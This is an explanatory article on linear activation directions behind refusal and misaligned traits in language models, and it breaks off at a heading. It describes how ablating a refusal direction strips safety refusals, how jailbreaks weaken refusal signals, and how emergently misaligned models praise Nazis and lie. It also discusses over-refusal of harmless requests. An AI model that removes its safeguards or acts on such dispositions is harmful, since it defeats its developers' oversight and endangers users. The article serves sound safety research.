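# Evidence that misaligned dispositions in language models concentrate in a few linear directions

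## Linear directions and how they are tested

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers can change these activations while the model runs. Adding one fixed list of numbers to them can make the model refuse harmless requests, flatter its user or express malice, and removing the same component can suppress the behaviour. The list is a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. A behaviour is compact if one or a few such directions control it.

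A misaligned disposition is a tendency to respond, across many prompts, in a way that runs against what developers and users want. If such dispositions lay along a few linear directions, developers could monitor those directions and remove them easily. However, most of the evidence comes from traits that experimenters induced with contrasting prompts or narrow training data, then measured with methods designed to find single directions. It is therefore unclear whether compactness is a general property of misaligned dispositions or a product of the training and measurement. The clearest case of control by one direction is the refusal of harmful requests, which is a trained safety behaviour rather than a misaligned disposition.

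### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in many experiments, has 4,096. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate has a special meaning, which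 is a good reason to look for directions instead.

A direction is a vector of length one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b align:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 between two trait directions is therefore far above chance, but the directions are still far from identical.

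The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions. Steering does not require the full hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) relies on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work in practice. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added at one layer passes through non-linear functions in every later layer, so the architecture does not guarantee a proportionate effect further on, even though the residual stream is additive. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a direction controls a behaviour.

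### Finding a direction, adding it, removing it

The usual recipe is difference-in-means. Run the model on examples with a trait and average the activations at one layer and token position. Do the same for examples without the trait, and subtract:

r = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and the averages are (3, 1, 0) with the trait and (1, 1, 0) without it. The difference is (2, 0, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0, 0) when scaled to length one.

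Steering adds a multiple a of the direction to the activation x:

x′ = x + a r

With a = 2, an activation of (0.5, 0.4, 1) becomes (2.5, 0.4, 1). A negative a pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r, where r has length one:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

Here rᵀx is the dot product of r and x. For x = (2.5, 0.4, 1) and r = (1, 0, 0), it is 2.5, and subtracting 2.5r from x leaves (0, 0.4, 1). Ablation sets the component along r to zero, which may not be its normal value. In this example, its average without the trait was 1. Ablation can therefore produce activations that ordinary text would never produce.

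Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these formulas to refusal. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and computed a candidate vector for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then kept the candidate that worked best on validation prompts. They called the result an "existence proof" and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". They added the vector at a single layer but ablated it at every layer and token position, so that no later layer could restore the component.

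Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without a trait from the average with it, so it returns exactly one vector even if the trait has several separate mechanisms. Getting one direction from this method is therefore no evidence that only one exists. For example, flattery might move a model's activations from (1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0), while giving in to a user's false claim moves them from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0). If a researcher labels both as sycophancy and mixes them in equal numbers, their average is (2, 2, 0) and the difference from neutral text is (1, 1, 0), which lies between the directions of the two mechanisms and matches neither. Ablating that direction makes the averages with and without the trait identical, but it leaves flattery at (1, −1, 0), giving in at (−1, 1, 0) and neutral text at (0, 0, 0), so all three can still be distinguished in later layers.

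### Four claims about a direction

Researchers make four different claims about directions, and it is easy to run them together:

- An observer can read the trait from the direction, because rᵀx is higher on examples that have it.
- Steering along the direction produces the trait.
- Ablating the direction removes the trait.
- No other direction does the same.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three claims: that a concept can be read linearly from activations, that a model can be steered along a direction, and the stronger claim that activations are additive mixtures of such directions.

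Readability is easy to establish but proves little. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them, and any of these differences could separate the two groups' average activations.

Claims about steering need a control, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. A vector can lower the refusal rate just by garbling the output, since garbled text contains no refusals. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran an unusually thorough version of this test on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Raj chose each layer and strength on one set of questions, froze them, and tested them on another. Across 109 such settings, the model chose between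 two answers, and steering moved the probability of the trait-matching one by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Three kinds of control vector had almost no effect: random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. These comparisons are good evidence that the effect depends on the particular direction.

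Steering is weaker evidence about what a direction represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions on social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters while keeping each direction fixed. Under the original lettering, steering raised the target answer's lead over the alternative by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. When A came to mean "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering still favoured the old target letter, by 3.00, and shifted answers slightly away from the intended meaning (−0.33). Much of the apparent control over the model's judgement was therefore control over which letter it chose. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors from these figures, so a random-direction control alone would not have caught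 the problem. On another dataset, of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so each case has to be checked separately.

Free-form answers are a harder test than multiple choice. Raj had a language model grade open-ended responses from 0 to 4. The sycophancy score was 2.29 without steering, fell to 1.35 when Raj steered down, and rose to 2.77 when Raj steered up. The score for hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. Raj had chosen steering strengths that preserved performance on three general benchmarks. On school mathematics problems that weren't used to choose the strengths, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average, though the drop was within the margin of error in most individual settings.

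Ablation tests whether a trait depends on the direction r, and its result can differ from that of steering. Steering along r might produce flattery even though the model normally produces flattery without using r, in which case ablating r would not remove it. Ablation can also succeed where steering fails. If many behaviours depend on what r carries, removing r may eliminate the trait along with many other behaviours. Researchers therefore rerun general tests of knowledge and reasoning on the ablated model before they accept the result.

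The phrase "a single direction" most strongly suggests that the direction is unique, but this claim has the least support. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue against it in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small multiple a of a vector v to the activation changes the model's output scores by roughly a J v, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each coordinate of the activation. If another nonzero vector u has no effect on the output, so that J u = 0, then adding any multiple of u to v leaves the steering effect unchanged. Infinitely many vectors then steer the model in the same way and cannot be distinguished by its behaviour alone.

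Their experiments are less decisive than the algebra. In two small models, they added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, and found negligible differences. But the added vectors had length one, which may be small compared with the steering vectors. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered outputs received similar scores. Scores would also be similar if both vectors had very little effect, so this result is evidence against a unique steering direction only where both vectors clearly changed the trait.

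Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, have stronger evidence because they used gradient descent to search for vectors that induce refusal when added and remove it when ablated. They found cones of such vectors, meaning sets of perpendicular vectors for which every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also showed that two perpendicular directions need not be independent, since intervening on one can change how strongly the other appears in later layers.

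Cosine similarity is also a weak guide to mechanism. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another, 1,176 times, and compared each effect with the cosine between the two behaviours' directions. The rank correlation was 0.29. Ignoring signs, it was 0.04, so the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the effect. Two trait directions with a high cosine may share a mechanism, but showing this requires an intervention.

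### Counting directions

A researcher who wants to know how many directions a trait occupies needs a collection of measurements, such as activations on many prompts or the shifts that many training runs cause. A common summary is the participation ratio, computed from the variances along the perpendicular axes that principal component analysis finds:

effective dimension = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

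Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 100/66, or about 1.5, because one of the three directions dominates. Three equal variances give exactly 3. A tiny variance in a new direction barely changes the ratio, but it adds one to the rank of the data, which counts every direction in use equally.

The ratio tends to underestimate the true dimension when there are few samples. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derived an approximate rule for well-behaved data: 1/measured value ≈ 1/number of examples + 1/number of recorded coordinates + 1/true value. A true dimension of 100, measured with 100 examples in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, comes out at about 49. When the examples are a handful of fine-tuned models, the measured value cannot exceed the number of models, so a low value may reflect the small sample more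 than the trait.

The ratio also measures how much activations vary, which may not match how much they affect behaviour. Gao and colleagues split their steering vectors into parts and found that a component with 15.4% of the squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter-following effect.

### Models trained to misbehave

Many experiments on misaligned directions start from emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in the data had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. The resulting model misbehaved far outside programming. It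 praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

Two controls in the original study suggested that the insecure code itself was not the whole cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user requested for educational purposes did not appear to either. The evidence from the educational control has since weakened, because Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after that training when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

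The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it covers, and the two open models among them also have more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also depends on the context in which a question is asked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain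 questions, but to 25% when instructed to format its answers as Python strings. A direction extracted from the plain questions alone could easily fail to capture this disposition.

Directions could explain emergent misalignment. Insecure code and praise for Nazis have little in common on the surface, so training on the first may lead to the second by shifting some internal quantity that both depend on. To look for this quantity, researchers build "model organisms" (a term borrowed from biology), which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They can then cleanly compare the model before and after training, though they also choose the data, the training method and the fault.

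One of those choices is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. The experimenter freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, giving W + BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. The number of columns in B is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 17 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32, the setting Schreiber and Goldstein used, adjusts about 262,000. At rank one, B is a single column and the adapter can only add multiples of that vector to the layer's output, whatever the input, so some of the model's compactness results from the choice of adapter.

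The other tool used in later experiments is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature, or latent, has its own direction in activation space. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained one with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations and looked for latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. Unlike difference-in-means, this method does not require anyone to name the trait before building the dictionary. But each latent is a single direction, so the method will split a mechanism that spans several dimensions across separate latents.

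## The refusal direction

Refusal is easier to study than most dispositions because a model usually either declines a request or answers it. Developers also train chat models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, so experimenters do not have to induce the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they tested, which came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later work has confirmed that one direction can be used to increase or reduce refusal, but it has also found other directions that have the same effect, and different directions for different reasons to refuse.

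### One vector in each of 13 models

Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. With 32 layers and five token positions between the instruction and the answer, Llama 3 8B had 160 candidates.

Generating full answers with each candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at the first token of the answer. A given model begins most of its refusals with the same few words, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". If P is the total probability of those openings, the refusal metric is

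log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is zero when P is one half and positive when refusal is more likely than not. Arditi and colleagues considered only candidate directions that met three conditions, and chose the one whose ablation lowered the metric most on 32 harmful validation prompts. Adding the direction had to raise the average metric above zero on 32 harmless prompts, ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on those harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition excludes directions close to the output, which might only represent the word "I". Ablating such a direction would stop the model from writing that word without affecting its decision to refuse.

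The chosen vectors ranged in depth from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Adding the vector brought the average refusal metric on harmless prompts to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, but only to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which is barely above even odds of refusal.

The main ablation test used 100 new harmful instructions and measured whether each answer contained a stock refusal phrase and whether a separate classifier judged it safe. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, an ablated model answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by stating that no such proof exists.

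Adding the vector increased refusals on a set of 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model gave a false reason rather than just a stock phrase, which suggests that the vector represents something about danger as well as refusal.

The effects of ablation were fairly specific to refusal. Scores on most tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of error, with exceptions in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. An ablated Llama 3 8B could still write a refusal sentence when asked, so ablation had not just blocked certain words.

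The refusal direction also seems to be shared across languages. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a direction extracted in one language also works in other languages the model was safety-trained in. This is good evidence that the direction does not depend on particular English words.

Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their tests support this in a limited sense, since ablating the vector removed most refusals and adding it produced them. But they kept only the best candidate, so the tests could not show whether a quite different vector would have worked equally well.

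### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search for refusal vectors in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Adding a vector had to induce refusal, and ablating it had to remove refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. This search uses a vector's effect on the model's output, whereas difference-in-means uses only average activations.

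The search found vectors that controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vector, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised vector lowered it only to 56.7. Across the models, the optimised vectors reduced the damage by 40% on average. Much of the damage therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction, not from removing refusal itself.

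Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of vectors that control refusal. Take N perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N. The cone they span is the set of all mixtures

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λ is zero or positive and at least one is positive

In two dimensions, with b₁ pointing right and b₂ pointing up, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. The weights cannot be negative because −b₁ would push the model away from refusal. The researchers tested 256 randomly sampled mixtures from each cone.

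All the models tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, but the cones became less effective as their dimension rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the least effective mixtures of directions became much weaker at five dimensions. The larger Qwen models supported larger cones than the smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model). Inducing refusal was also easier than removing it. In the Qwen models, even when many of the vectors sampled from a cone no longer removed refusal, nearly all of them still induced it.

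A model with only one refusal direction could still contain a five-dimensional cone of vectors that induce refusal, so such a cone is weaker evidence against a single mechanism than it may seem. Suppose refusal depends only on a direction v, and take two perpendicular vectors, each 45 degrees from v on opposite sides. Every non-negative mixture of the two has a cosine of at least 0.71 with v, so adding it also adds some v. Five mutually perpendicular vectors can surround v in the same way, with a cosine of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45. A single direction explains ablation less well, because removing one of the five vectors from an activation along v leaves 80% of its component along v. This fits the finding that large cones were better at inducing refusal than at removing it.

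Perpendicular vectors do not settle the matter either. Let d be the difference-in-means direction and r a refusal direction perpendicular to it. At the layer where the experimenter ablates d, the component along r stays the same:

rᵀ(x − d dᵀx) = rᵀx

The next layer, however, takes the whole activation as input. If it writes along r only when the component along d is above some threshold, ablating d will also remove r one layer later. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of dependence on 128 harmful instructions, where ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. The two vectors might therefore act on the same mechanism.

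They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. They then searched for directions that were independent of d and of each other across the first 90% of layers, and found several. Each new direction removed fewer refusals than the last, though still far more than a random vector. The decline could mean that a model has only a few independent mechanisms, or that the search gets harder with each added constraint.

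The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from ablating several independent directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction reduced refusals further, and ablating four together had a larger effect than ablating d alone. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers produced no similar increase. If the independent directions had all acted on one mechanism, ablating the later ones should have had little further effect.

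Still, this combined test covers one small model. The experimenters also fitted every direction to reproduce the same answers and refusals, which they had generated by intervening with the difference-in-means vector d. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may decline a request because it is harmful, or because the model lacks the ability or information to answer it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, that have no determinate answer, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat it as a human being.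 The last comes from a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, and extracted each direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

In Gemma, refusal directions computed from repeated samples of one category were almost the same, with cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99. Directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and help with crimes were close together (0.92), while incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular (−0.06). The categories fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model cannot properly carry out.

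On its own, a cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is weak evidence for a common refusal component, because the method itself could produce it. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so their directions start from the same average activation. If the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests, and harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions that start from the harmless average meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of exactly 0.5. Two kinds of refusal can therefore have this cosine even if they differ from each other as much as each differs from an ordinary request.

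Steering gives better evidence. Joad and colleagues added each direction in turn while the model answered the same 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse. At the highest strength on Gemma, nearly every direction made the model refuse almost everything, so the agreement there is uninformative. At a lower strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of those it should answer. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed twice the strength to produce almost the same rates, 100% and 66%. The two directions have a cosine of only 0.41, yet they give nearly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals.

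On Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests is an exception to this pattern that doesn't show up in the averages. Steering along it did little to increase refusal at a strength that worked for the other ten directions. Refusal was 50% and over-refusal was 47%, compared with 50% on both for the unsteered model, whose scores reflect how the experimenters balanced the test set.

The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues used a language model to sort the steered answers by the reason given, with 25 prompts per direction. On Gemma, steering along the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities always produced answers about those limits. The direction for professional advice always produced safety or ethical objections, and the one for incomplete requests usually produced complaints that the request was unclear. When asked how to steal money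 from an old woman, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests said it did not understand and asked for more context. The separation was less clean on Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced safety objections.

Ablation also affected the categories differently. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety-derived direction and measured how often each model still refused the 47 prompts in each category. The table shows six of the 11 categories.

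| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

After the ablation, refusal rates in most non-safety categories were still about 30% to 50%, so these refusals rely partly on something other than the safety direction. They also rely partly on the safety direction, since Gemma had refused all 47 prompts in each category before the ablation and lost more than half of its non-safety refusals. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the experimenters chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, and the other two models may not have refused all of them before the ablation.

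If the categories share a component, a direction extracted from a mixture of them should capture it better than a direction from any one category. Joad and colleagues tested this on a common pool of prompts that each model normally refused. On Gemma, directions from single categories removed at most 14.1% of refusals, and most removed almost none. Directions from an even mixture of all 11 categories removed 45.8%, averaged over five random samples. This supports a shared component in Gemma, but the evidence from the other models is weaker. On Llama, mixed directions removed 37.9% on average, about the same as the best single category. On Qwen they removed 35.0%, and three single categories did better. The summary of the results lists much higher figures for the mixed direction, from 69.5% to 87.1%, but the detailed results show that those figures come from other ways of choosing the prompts.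 The most effective direction on Gemma removed only 40.6% of non-safety refusals.

Two directions taken from different prompts in the same safety dataset removed 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals, although repeated samples from that dataset usually gave directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. A failed ablation with one direction is therefore poor evidence that a model has no shared refusal component.

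Joad and colleagues also looked for shared structure with sparse autoencoders. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. Random lists of that length would share almost none. Adding a combination of ten top latents increased refusal and over-refusal together, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

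On this evidence, the 11 directions share a core of latents, and a smaller set of specialised latents affects the style and subject of the refusal. The size of the core is less certain, because a list of 1,000 latents may include many whose activity barely differs between the two groups, and the shared pool of harmless prompts could increase the overlap further. The meaning of the latents is also uncertain. A language model labelled one of them as harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

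### Judging harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues kept only validation and test prompts on which the models behaved as intended, refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal therefore coincided almost perfectly, so the direction could represent either. A further experiment gave evidence for harmfulness. In four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse, activations lined up with the refusal direction found after that training on harmful prompts, and much less so on harmless ones. These models did not refuse harmful requests by default, so the direction probably did not represent refusal alone.

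Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing markers.

At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the same request lay closer to other requests that the model accepted. The two positions are only a few tokens apart, but averaging activations at one instead of the other may extract a different concept.

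Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average at the end of the instruction to obtain a harmfulness direction. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction did. In Llama 2, however, they found that the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. They could not distinguish the directions by refusal rates alone, so they designed a task in which a harmful request calls for a positive answer. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model was supposed to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

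The model normally answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though both directions could make the model refuse.

The second result is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a negative word that a refusal direction might promote in any context. An example with a dangerous request suggests that the wording matters. The model correctly answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which taken literally would mean that the request was harmless. In an online discussion, a reader made the related objection that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal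 that vary with the context. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

Other results support the separation. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A monitor built on that signal can therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, such a monitor was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) also found that safety-trained models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

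Harmfulness is unlikely to be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that its direction varied across risk categories, whereas refusal directions were more consistent. This is compatible with the differences Joad and colleagues found, since many of those involved refusals unrelated to risk. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that, in the open model Olmo, subcategories of harm share a structured space but do not converge on one direction. It also warns that a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts by superficial wording, and can look accurate until someone tests it on a different kind of prompt.

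### What a single direction can still mean

A model can refuse for many reasons, but whether it refuses can depend on a single number, because it begins its answer either with a refusal or with something else. Signals about danger, missing information and missing abilities could all contribute to that number. If they do, steering along any signal's direction would make refusal more likely, even if the directions were quite different.

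This account would explain why 11 different directions produced almost the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal but led to different explanations in the answers. It would also explain why the harmfulness direction can trigger refusal while being almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. It is a plausible reading of the experiments, though none of them has traced the whole path from these signals to the first word of an answer. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B suggest that the path may have more than one final step.

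On this reading, "a single direction" means that one control determines whether a model refuses, not that only one vector can operate the control or that the vector contains the model's reasons. The usual measures of refusal also favour this simple description. Arditi and colleagues chose their vectors by the probability of a few opening words, and most later tests count each answer as a refusal or not. When Joad and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason given, they found differences between directions that had looked interchangeable. A disposition such as sycophancy has no standard opening words and can take many forms, so a single control over refusal is only weak evidence that one direction controls such a disposition.

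## Directions for sycophancy, malice and other character traits

To find a direction for sycophancy or malice, researchers have to make a model display the trait and then judge how strongly each answer shows it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this process in 2025 and called the resulting direction a persona vector. Others have since applied their method to hundreds of traits. It often yields vectors that can steer a model's behavior, but some later work shows that a trait with one name can have several directions.

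### Making a persona vector

The process starts from a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation), a set of questions and a scoring guide. For impoliteness, one prompt in a pair tells the model to be harsh, and the other tells it to stay polite and respectful. The questions should let the trait appear without asking for it. For malice, which these studies usually label "evil", *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has found a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer advises the user to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reused the process for 240 traits, with five pairs of prompts and 40 questions for each.

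The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), and the experimenter discards answers that didn't follow the instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used almost the same cut-off on 400 answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

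The last step is to average the residual stream at one layer over all tokens in each remaining answer, then take the difference in means between the two groups of answers.

The model was instructed to display the trait in one group of answers and its opposite in the other. A model that acts maliciously because a prompt told it to may not use the same mechanism as a model that is malicious without being told, and the extraction cannot distinguish the two. Because the extraction averages over the answer's tokens, the direction also reflects any vocabulary and style that accompany the trait.

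The recipe fails if the model will not perform the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. They extracted the vector from a publicly available fine-tune of the same model with weaker safeguards and added it to the original. The evil score then peaked at 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so the effect varied greatly from answer to answer. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a usable direction. Even with the vector added, the original model refused some requests partway through its written reasoning, after writing that the content was becoming harmful.

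### Steering, monitoring and fine-tuning

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several uses for persona vectors, including monitoring. Before the model answers, a developer takes the dot product of a trait's vector with the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict how strongly the answer will show that trait.

The vector can also help developers control the effects of fine-tuning, which can change a model's character in unintended ways. To screen training data, the developer measures how far each example's activations differ from the original model's along the vector, and flags examples likely to shift the trait. The developer can also add the vector during training, even though this pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. If the added vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise cause, training builds less of that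 shift into the weights, and the supplied shift disappears when the developer stops adding the vector. Both methods cover only traits for which someone thought to extract a vector.

The textbook reports that Feng and colleagues made ten steering vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions (for example, one for outgoing and one for solitary). For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly with steering strength (R² above 0.94).

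Zeng and colleagues got less even results in a wider survey, which extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. At the highest strength, steering raised the scores of general traits such as sarcasm and sycophancy by an average of 21.4 points in Qwen3 and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. It raised traits of a competent agent, such as resourcefulness, by only 3.8 and 2.4 points. The researchers conclude that steering changes traits outside a model's default character more than its default traits. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because they counted a trait as a default only if it already scored at least 70 out of 100, and they did not systematically steer downwards.

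Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3 with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. This would not happen if the traits could be adjusted independently. But adding two full-strength vectors also changes the model's activations more than adding one, and they did not test random vectors of the same length, so general disruption could explain some of these failures.

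### The Assistant Axis

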